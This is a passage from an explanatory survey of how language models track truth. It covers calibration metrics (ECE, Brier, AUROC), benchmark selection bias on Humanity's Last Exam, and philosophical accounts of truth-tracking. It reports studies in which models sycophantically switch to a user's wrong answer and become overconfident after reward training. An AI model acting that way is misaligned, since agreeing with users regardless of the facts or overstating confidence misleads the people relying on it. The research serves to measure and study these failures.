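Training can't replace these routes. A model can benefit from the centuries of people correcting one another that human writing reflects. But if a fact changes after training, the model's answer can reflect the change only through an active route.

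Reynolds then lists what an arrangement needs in order to catch and fix a new error:

- Information about the facts has to reach it.
- It has to be able to register a mismatch between the facts and its output.
- The check must not simply repeat the original mistake.
- The mismatch has to be specific enough to guide a correction.
- The correction has to happen in time.

A thermometer with a separately calibrated drift monitor fails only the last requirement if everyone ignores the monitor's alerts.

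An arrangement can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and Reynolds gives no rule for weighing one requirement against another. If one arrangement has a more independent checker and another gives more precise error reports, neither has to rank above the other. He therefore rejects a single score and describes an arrangement by a profile, which lists its routes to the facts and how they check one another.

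The account predicts that a tool will help only with tasks that need the route it adds. For example, access to medical guidelines should help with questions the guidelines answer, but not with questions that require measuring a particular patient. The HalluHard results partly fit this prediction, since web search mainly reduced invented sources.

A simpler explanation is that search supplies information and helps wherever that information was missing. Reynolds concedes that it predicts the same pattern. He proposes to fix both accounts in advance and see which better predicts results for new combinations of tools and tasks. He has tried this comparison only on simulated data, so nobody knows yet whether his profiles would predict better.

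Reynolds counts a reviewer as part of the arrangement only if the review can still change the answer or how people use it. This is a reply to the possible objection that any model tracks the truth if the arrangement includes a diligent enough reviewer. The limit is sensible, but it means two customers of the same product can have arrangements of very different quality.

His argument works better against a single overall score than against numbers in general. An arrangement has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate on a given task, just as a model does. A hospital could measure both rates for a model with the hospital's guidelines attached, and again without them.

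### Lopez-Paz on invariance

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, objects to a different number, the probability that a model gives to a statement. His argument has five steps:

1. The standard training method, maximum likelihood, teaches a model to produce text that is probable given its training data.
2. Improbable things can be true. Somebody wins the lottery.
3. Probable text can be false. If the training data repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, the model would make that sentence probable.
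4. Objective facts stay the same when the point of view changes. Lopez-Paz takes this from Nozick's later book, *Invariances* (2001). In relativity, for example, an object's length depends on the observer, but the space-time interval between two events doesn't.
5. We should therefore judge a statement by whether it holds up across relevant changes of source and context, and not by its probability in one body of text.

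Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute, but they show less than they seem to, because a sign can be useful without being necessary or sufficient for what it indicates. Dark clouds are a useful sign of rain, even though they don't always bring it and rain sometimes falls without them. Similarly, if a model gives high probability to most true statements and few false ones, its probabilities carry information about the truth, whatever happens in the Berlin case.

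Step 5 poses a harder problem because it requires knowing which changes are relevant. Translating "What is the capital?" into Spanish shouldn't change the answer, but changing the country should. Lopez-Paz accepts that no one can list the relevant changes in advance, and says that scientists discover them along with the facts.

Lopez-Paz also sketches a procedure in which the model first suggests perspectives that might affect the answer, such as those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist looking at the same symptoms. It answers from each perspective, then extracts what the answers have in common. If they share nothing, it should abstain. Tests that reword a question rely on a similar idea. He reports no experiment with the procedure, and he says that evidence for an earlier training method based on invariance was limited.

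He also concedes that one model's perspectives are not independent sources. If all its training data gave the answer as Berlin, all three doctors would answer Berlin too. Catching that error requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments, which brings his position close to Reynolds's.

Stability across contexts is also only part of tracking the truth. The always-yes model gives the same answer from every perspective, whatever the facts are. A good test has to include changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that shouldn't.

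Lopez-Paz argues that a model needs a principle of invariance however much data it has, because the world keeps producing new contexts.

### Necessary truths

"17 is prime" could not have been false. Nozick's condition 3 depends on what someone would believe if it were false, and that is unclear. Roush's version fails because it conditions on the claim being false, which has probability 0.

Roush uses different conditions for knowledge of logic. For a person to know that one statement implies another, their beliefs in the two must move together, so that accepting the first usually comes with accepting the second. To know a logical truth that isn't an implication, the person must be disposed to believe it whatever else they believe. People don't always meet the condition for implication. Arló-Costa cites experiments in which people bet more on "Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist"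 than on "Linda is a bank teller", though the first can't be true without the second.

For a language model, an easier fix is to test a family of statements, such as "n is prime" for each whole number n from 1 to 100. Of these statements, 25 are true and 75 are false, so the model has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate even though each statement is necessarily true or necessarily false.

Now suppose the model says yes to every odd number. It affirms 24 of the 25 primes, missing only the number 2, and 26 of the 75 other numbers. Its hit rate is 0.96, its false-alarm rate is 0.35, and its gap is 0.61, slightly better than the selective model's. But it is responding to whether a number is odd, not whether it is prime. If it is tested only on odd numbers, it says yes to all of them, so its gap is 0.

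### Popular falsehoods

A model that repeats whatever most texts assert can look even better. Suppose most texts assert 76 of the 80 true statements in the test and 5 of the 20 false ones. The model's hit rate is 0.95, its false-alarm rate is 0.25 and its accuracy is 91%. But on the nine statements that most texts get wrong, the model rejects all four truths and affirms all five falsehoods, so the gap between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate is −1.

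Such a model still has some connection to the facts. If France had a different capital, people would have written different books, and the model would have learned a different answer. The model depends on the people who wrote the texts, so it tracks the truth as well as they do, at least until the facts change. Reynolds adds that propaganda can affect a model as lastingly as careful measurement does. Testing whether a model does more than repeat common opinion requires questions where common opinion is wrong.

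### Models that follow their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. If a user believes 80% of the true statements in the test and 20% of the false ones, a model that always agrees with her has a hit rate of 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and a likelihood ratio of 4, just like the selective model.

A user learns nothing from a model that would agree with her whether she was right or wrong, though a stranger who doesn't know her opinions could learn something from its answers. Reynolds describes sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target. To detect it, a researcher has to change the user's opinion while keeping the facts the same.

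*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a version of this design. In one example, a multiple-choice question has helium as its correct answer and hydrogen as option B. When the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", the model switches to B, which is wrong. In another run, the user gives no opinion, and the researchers swap the labels so that helium is option B. The model again switches to B, which is now correct. Its output changes in the same way in both runs, but only the second change follows the truth. The researchers kept only questions on which the model switched to the user's answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

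Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, measured the frequency of sycophancy on 12,165 yes/no questions taken from real Chinese searches. They asked Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each question on its own, then with "I believe the answer is Yes", and then with "I believe the answer is No". The models could reply yes, no or uncertain, and ran with and without step-by-step reasoning.

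A wrong opinion from the user lowered accuracy in five of the six settings, by at most 5.2 percentage points, but more individual answers changed than that drop suggests. Without reasoning, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Since its accuracy fell by no more than 5.2 points, many other answers must have become right. Models were easier to sway when their first answer was "uncertain". With reasoning on, Qwen changed 56.1% of its uncertain answers to the user's wrong answer.

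Telling the models to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but didn't raise the other two models' accuracy. In some cases, right answers became uncertain.

A model can also resist its user because it resists everyone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took exam questions that four recent models answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, varying only who made the claim. The models followed users more often than neutral third parties, but they followed apparently expert sources far more often than users. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that it wasn't just trying to please the user.

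The researchers then added questions that the models had got wrong, each with a claim supporting the right answer, so that half the claims were true. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much better on sycophancy alone, but it adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

Sycophancy and willingness to accept good corrections may be hard to separate. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed out 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer good corrections from reliable sources.

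These adoption rates mix true claims with false ones, so they don't show which model tracks the truth better. If both halves of the questions count equally, Sonnet 5's 98% means it accepted at least 96% of the credible source's false claims, and its acceptance rates for true and false claims can differ by at most 4 points. Sonnet 5 was hardly using its own knowledge to filter what it was told, though this isn't clearly a fault, since the prompt described the source as reliable. Opus 5's 27% could come from accepting 54% of the true claims and none of the false ones, which would be impressive, or from accepting 27% of each, which would mean it rejected claims equally often whether they were true or false.

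## Calibration, or whether confidence matches the share of right answers

Hit rates and false-alarm rates treat every answer as a plain yes or no. Calibration takes the model's confidence into account as well. A model is calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other level. If c is the confidence in an answer and y is its correctness label, this means

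$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A single answer can't show whether 70% was the right level of confidence, because the answer is either right or wrong. Calibration therefore describes a set of answers, and it can differ from one set to another.

### The reliability diagram and ECE

To check calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. A point below it means overconfidence, and a point above it means underconfidence.

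Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by how many answers each group contains:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number of answers in group b, acc_b is the share of those that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that the average confidence equals the share of right answers in every group.

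Models A and B, which each got six questions right and four wrong, have very different scores:

| | Confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| | 0.70 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 |

A's ECE is 0 and B's is 0.31, but A's confidence doesn't help a user choose among its answers. A user who accepts only the answers B gives with confidence above 0.90 gets six right answers and no wrong ones.

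Someone planning to ask 1,000 similar questions can use A's figure to predict that about 600 answers will be right. B's average confidence of 0.85 would suggest 850.

B's miscalibration is also easier to fix. Replacing 0.95 with 1 and 0.70 with 0 reduces its ECE to 0, although ten answers are too few to justify such a drastic rule. No rule of this kind can make A more informative, because it would change every 0.60 to the same new number.

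Any model that can roughly estimate its overall accuracy on a test can match A's score by giving that estimate as its confidence in every answer. A low ECE is impressive only if the confidence varies from answer to answer.

### How the grouping changes the score

If all ten of B's answers go into one group, their average confidence is 0.85 and their share of right answers is 0.60, so B's ECE falls from 0.31 to 0.25. B was slightly underconfident when right and badly overconfident when wrong, and these errors partly cancel in a single group. Merging groups can lower the ECE of a set of answers but can't raise it.

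Very narrow groups cause the opposite problem, because they contain so few answers that even a perfectly calibrated model can look miscalibrated. Suppose such a model gives ten answers a confidence of 0.60. It has a 25% chance of getting exactly six right, and over many such tests the share of right answers differs from 0.60 by an average of 0.12. ECE counts misses in both directions as errors, so misses in different groups don't cancel. If every answer has its own group, the gap is 0.40 for a right answer and 0.60 for a wrong one, and the model's expected ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.48.

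The average gap between confidence and the share of right answers that arises by chance shrinks slowly as the sample grows. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers in a group, so a group at 0.60 confidence needs 1,000 answers to reduce the gap to about 0.012. A model can look worse calibrated on a small test than on a large one just because of this chance error.

ECE also depends on where the boundaries between groups fall. If a model gives a confidence of 0.49 to 50 wrong answers and 0.51 to 50 right ones, its ECE is 0.49 with a boundary at 0.50, but 0 when all 100 answers are in one group.

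Smoothed versions of ECE remove these boundaries. SmoothECE, which Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran introduced in 2024, takes a moving average of the errors (label minus confidence). At each level of confidence, it gives most weight to answers with confidence close to that level. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages, giving more weight to levels with more answers. In the example, the errors of −0.49 and +0.49 occur at confidences only 0.02 apart, so they nearly cancel unless the averaging window is extremely narrow. The result is close to 0, as it should be, since moving each confidence by 0.01 would make the model perfectly calibrated.

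Smoothing prevents a tiny change in confidence from causing a large jump in the score. The evaluator still has to choose the window's width, or a rule for setting it, and a small sample still gives a noisy result.

Another variant squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. This root mean square (RMS) error gives more weight to large gaps and is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups. For B it is 0.44.

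### Before and after post-training

In an early study from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability that Anthropic's models assigned to the letter of each option in multiple-choice questions. The larger models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size.

These were base models, which have learned only to predict the next token. Post-training then teaches a base model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a reward. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model looked overconfident after reinforcement learning, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the overconfidence.

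OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same change in a more capable model. On part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. This is about a tenfold increase, but the error is still modest compared with the results below.

A calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose a model gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10, and on questions like this one, its options are right at exactly those rates. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it is rewarded 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. If it always gives its top answer, it is rewarded 60% of the time. Training for reward therefore pushes the top answer's probability toward 1, even though that answer is still right only 60% of the time. Next-token prediction doesn't have this effect, because its penalty is the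 negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text, and that penalty becomes very large when the probability is close to zero.

### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

The probability of a letter can't measure confidence on an open question, which a model might answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole sentence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are also calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, mostly with the help of another language model. The share of replies in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 0.70, and the answer is labelled correct if Paris is right.

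Researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, SimpleQA and two sets of math problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a full sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as far larger ones, although they got fewer questions right.

Nobody trains base models to do this. The explanation starts with what poor calibration would cost during training. Suppose a base model puts 0.70 on its top meaning across many questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower the probability of every wording of the top answer until they add up to 0.60, and raise everything else in proportion. The part of its training penalty that depends on this split would fall:

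$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696 \qquad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is unproven in general, but it is fairly weak because it doesn't require the model to be close to the best possible one.

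An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. To make the answer Paris less likely, it has to lower the probability of starting with "Paris", and also of starting with an opening such as "It's", to the extent that this opening leads to Paris. The model probably has that information from the start for a simple question about capitals, but it doesn't for a long calculation.

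So, according to the theory, calibration should survive only in models that are trained to predict text and can predict their own answers. A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model supports the part about training. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained to follow instructions by imitating example answers, which is still next-token prediction. The third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was badly miscalibrated. This suggests that the training objective caused the miscalibration, rather than instruction-following itself, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

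Step-by-step reasoning made even base models poorly calibrated on the math problems, where they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the 50 replies gave it. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

To test the part about foresight directly, the researchers also trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen base models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a grade-school problem alone. Models whose add-ons predicted this better were better calibrated. The test needs no answer key, so it might provide a warning of poor calibration on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

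Base models learn from text, so their calibration can only be as good as the match between the text and the facts. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but they didn't test this. The model that repeats popular falsehoods has the same weakness. The base models' good results also have limited practical value for most users, who talk to post-trained models that often reason before answering.

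### One reply, or the ability to answer

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of calibration. Response calibration compares the model's confidence with whether a particular reply is right. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of replies that would be right if the model answered it an unlimited number of times.

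The model that answers Canberra 60% of the time has an expected accuracy of 0.60. Its ideal response confidence is 1 when it answers Canberra and 0 when it answers Sydney. Its ideal capability confidence is 0.60 in both cases.

Yang and colleagues measure both kinds of error with a mean squared difference (a Brier score, which the next section explains). Suppose the confidence is 0.70. The capability error is (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01. The average response error is much larger, because 60% of replies have a label of 1 and 40% have a label of 0:

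$$0.6 \times (0.7 - 1)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.25$$

The difference, 0.24, is the variance of the label, 0.6 × 0.4. Yang and colleagues prove that the two errors always differ by this variance, averaged over the questions. Even a nearly perfect estimate of capability can therefore score very badly against single replies.

The distinction between confidence in one response and expected accuracy matters when a system can try a problem many times, as when it writes code that can be tested automatically. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts. Its first attempt will probably fail, and a perfect confidence score for that response would then be 0. That score makes more attempts look pointless, but the model has a 99.9% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. Yang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B would succeed at least once in several attempts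 at problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. When they based the predictions on whether one reply was correct, the squared error rose from 0.05 for one attempt to 0.15 for 64. Predictions based on the model's expected accuracy had almost no error.

One study estimated expected accuracy from 100 replies per question, for three open models on seven sets of questions, and asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly before it saw any reply. On SimpleQA Verified, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a squared error of 0.47, worse than the 0.31 expected from random numbers. A correction fitted to questions with known answers cut the error to 0.03, but much of that gain may come from accounting for how rarely the model gets these questions right. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, had an error of only 0.02 on MATH-500 without correction.

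A probe, which is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal activations, did better than random numbers for every model on every set. Running a probe takes less computation than generating one token, but it requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of the leading models don't give.

A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement doesn't establish capability. If a model wrongly answers Sydney in 90 of 100 replies, its semantic confidence in Sydney is 0.90, but its expected accuracy is at most 0.10.

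### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Estimating a model's uncertainty by sampling dozens of replies to every question takes a lot of compute. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to output that estimate directly.

The researchers first drew several replies to each training question and turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then used the similarities between these lists to calculate entropy, a measure of how much the replies differ in meaning. It is 0 if all the replies mean the same thing and about 0.69 if half share one meaning and the other half share an unrelated one.

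An entropy of 0.69 isn't a probability of error, so the next step was to convert it into one. Jenane and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong:

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}$$

Here s is the entropy, u is the estimated chance of a wrong answer, and the data determine A and B. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to reason about its answer and then state a number close to u. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the stated number and u, with no extra reward for coming closer than 0.05.

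They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions and tested it on held-out questions from the same sets and on grade-school math, which wasn't in the training data. A rival version learned from a squared-error reward based on whether each answer was right or wrong. All the figures are ECEs in percentage points:

| | Factual questions | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0 | 32.2 |
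| Original model, reasoning first | 34.2 | 22.3 |
| Trained on right-or-wrong labels | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| Trained on entropy | 7.2 | 3.2 |

Training on labels improved the model's calibration on factual questions but made it slightly worse than the original's on math. Entropy training improved calibration on both. The two trained versions were about equally good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so most of the difference in calibration came from the scale of their confidence scores. The experiment covers one fairly small model, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

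The entropy target also depends only on the question, so a model that matched it perfectly would state the same uncertainty whether it answered Sydney or Canberra. In that respect, the method targets capability more than confidence in a particular response.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Calibration is much worse on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built with nearly 1,000 contributors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the original 3,000 questions, for which models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Every model tested got less than 10% right and had an RMS calibration error above 80 percentage points.

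These figures partly reflect how the organizers chose the questions. They tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed.

This kind of selection can make a perfectly calibrated model look very overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 700 right. If the organizers delete those 700 questions, only the 300 it got wrong remain. On this smaller test, the model has 70% confidence, 0% accuracy and a calibration error of 70 points. In practice it would do a little better, because its answers vary and it would get some of the remaining questions right on a second try.

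The bias can also affect models that were not used in the selection. Suppose a second calibrated model also gives 70% confidence and gets 700 of the original questions right, including 600 that the first model got right. It then gets 100 of the 300 questions the first model missed, so its accuracy on those is 33% and its calibration error is 37 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, it would get 210 of the 300 right and have no calibration error. The size of the bias therefore depends on how much newer models make the same mistakes as the models used in the selection.

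The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) reasonably argue in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models should recognize when questions exceed their abilities. A graduate student asked about the tendons attached to a small bone in a hummingbird would have some idea that the question was hard. But a model that learned to lower its confidence on HLE might become underconfident on ordinary questions. HLE is useful for measuring how well calibrated models are on questions that earlier models failed, but it doesn't measure their typical calibration error.

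The table shows results for three models from the consortium's paper and for the three most accurate entries on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is 100 minus the accuracy, which is the calibration error a model would have if it stated 100% confidence after every answer.

| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always stating 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
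| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 74.7 |
| Leaderboard, first | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 |
| Leaderboard, second | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| Leaderboard, third | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |

Calibration errors have fallen a long way, but an overconfident model's error tends to fall as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same. The leader's error of 39 is less than half of GPT-4o's, but not far below the 45 that the leader would get by claiming certainty every time. Comparing the entries in second and third place is more informative, because they get almost the same share of questions right. Their errors are 20 and 51, a difference that better knowledge can't explain.

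In April 2025, the organizers cut the set to 2,500 questions by removing those that had errors or were easy to look up. A separate version, HLE-Rolling, replaced some easy questions with harder ones in September 2026, according to Scale Labs. If "easy" means that current models answer the questions correctly, the replacement repeats the original bias.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because confident, correct answers get marked wrong. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's organizers partly replicated that finding.

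### Whether models have degrees of belief

Describing a model's confidence suggests that the model has degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether experiments can show that models have them. They argue that researchers generally mean such descriptions literally, because many researchers want models to be honest about their own internal states, which requires models to have those states.

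It is plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of belief, but the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers can use a model's internal activations to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that they work like beliefs, let alone beliefs that come in degrees.

A model's stated confidence is one random draw from several numbers it could have produced, and agreement among samples depends on settings that the user chooses. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of samples that answer Canberra from 0.60 to 0.78, although the model's weights, where any credence would presumably be stored, haven't changed. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 with unrestricted sampling is the least arbitrary choice, because it matches the conditions of training. Even then, they see no established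 mechanism that would make the samples reflect credences.

A model's token probabilities apply to words, so they don't directly give its credence, or degree of belief, in a claim. Adding up the probabilities for all forms of "yes", and likewise for "no", while ignoring other tokens doesn't solve this, because it leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. If a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and puts 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of belief. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also change the probabilities.

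One can reply that calibration doesn't require belief, because its definition involves only a number and a correctness label. A table of how often it has rained on each date can give calibrated forecasts, and nobody thinks the table believes anything. Keeling and Street agree that if people only want calibrated estimates, the estimates needn't reflect credences, but they object that many researchers want more than calibration.

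The reply works for measuring truth-tracking, but it doesn't support claims about honesty, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. The problem with settings also arises in practice. If a model's top answers to a group of questions are right 60% of the time, and their sample share is 0.60 at one setting and 0.78 at another, the model is calibrated only at the first. A calibration result therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, its temperature and the source of its confidence.

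### Opposite errors and new questions

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) overall and still be poorly calibrated on individual subjects. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions, all with 70% confidence, and gets 90 of the history questions and 50 of the law questions right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence is 20 points too low in history and 20 points too high in law. A lawyer who relied on the overall score would expect 30 of the law answers to be wrong, when 50 are.

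Checking each subject separately is the obvious remedy, but it needs a lot of data. If 1,000 answers are spread evenly over 20 subjects and ten levels of confidence, each combination has only five answers. At a confidence of 0.60, a perfectly calibrated model's share of right answers would then differ from 0.60 by an average of 0.17 by chance, almost as much as the 0.20 error the check should detect. Using one overall figure per subject would give 50 answers for each, enough to notice a problem in law, but it wouldn't show which levels of confidence are affected.

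A model that is calibrated on one test can also be miscalibrated on a harder or easier one. If Model A's stated confidence stays at 60% on a test where it gets 30% right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. On a test where it gets 90% right, its ECE is also 0.30, but it is now underconfident. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so readers also need the average confidence and the accuracy to tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

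A change of topic can also worsen calibration in a model trained to be calibrated. The version that Jenane and colleagues trained on right-or-wrong labels lost all its gains when the questions changed from factual ones to math. Corrections such as Platt scaling carry the same risk, because they are fitted to how often a given score goes with a wrong answer on one particular mix of questions. A clinic can't assume that a correction fitted to trivia will hold for questions about drug doses. It would have to grade a sample of the model's answers to the clinic's own questions, and repeat this whenever the model changes.

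## Telling right answers from wrong ones, and scores that reward honest confidence

Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Model A states 60% after every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination.

### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. To calculate it, a researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong one. Each pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average of these scores.

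Models A and B each have six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. A gives both answers in every pair the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, the average for random scores. In each of B's pairs, the right answer has a confidence of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.70, so its AUROC is 1.0. A did better than B on ECE.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a researcher accepts every answer with confidence above a cutoff, then lowers the cutoff step by step from 1 to 0. At each step, the researcher plots the share of right answers accepted (the hit rate) against the share of wrong answers accepted (the false-alarm rate). The area under the curve equals the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

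AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If B stated 2% for its right answers and 1% for its wrong ones, its AUROC would still be 1.0, although its ECE would rise to 0.59. AUROC therefore works for scores that have no natural scale, such as the sum of an answer's logprobs. But a doctor who saw "2%" next to a correct diagnosis would probably ignore the diagnosis.

### Easy questions, confident errors and cutoffs

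A mixture of easy and hard questions can inflate AUROC. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, with the same confidence throughout each set:

| | Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.90 | 90 | 10 |
| Hard questions | 0.30 | 30 | 70 |

Within each set all the pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. When the sets are combined, there are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6,300 of them, where it is to an easy question and the wrong answer is to a hard one. The wrong answer has the higher confidence in 300, and the other 3,000 are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600 = 0.81.

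A model's ability to recognize hard questions helps people who ask both easy and hard questions, but it doesn't help someone who asks only hard ones, so the 0.81 would mislead them.

AUROC also gives every pair equal weight, so it can be high even when the most confident answers are wrong. For example, 100 answers might be ranked by confidence with the top 10 wrong, the next 50 right and the last 40 wrong. Each right answer outranks 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.80, but a user who accepts only the top 10 answers gets nothing right.

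AUROC is also harder to use when a test grades answers by degree, for example by how much their wording overlaps with a reference. It needs labels of right or wrong, so someone has to choose a cutoff. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared several uncertainty measures for GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions. The answer's negative log probability looked worse than the other measures when the cutoff was below 0.2, and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. They found no principled way to choose the cutoff.

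Huang and colleagues also object that AUROC depends on the model's accuracy. Their worked example uses a different metric, which is high for any uncertainty measure if nearly all the answers are good. This problem affects AUROC less, because random confidence scores give an average AUROC of 0.5 whether the model is right 10% or 90% of the time.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule grades the stated confidence itself. With c for the confidence and y for the correctness label, the two best-known rules are

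$$\text{Brier} = (c - y)^2 \qquad \text{logarithmic} = -\,[\,y \ln c + (1-y)\ln(1-c)\,]$$

Each is averaged over all the answers, and lower is better. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Here are all four measures for the two models:

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.1975 | 0.51 |

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the actual probability. For the Brier score, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c. The expected score is

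$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't change p(1 − p) by stating a different number. The other term, (c − p)², is never negative and is 0 only when c = p. If p is 0.7, for example, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while 50% gives 0.25 and 100% gives 0.30.

Similar-looking rules can lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between c and y, the rule would reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it stated 70%, but only 0.30 if it stated 100%.

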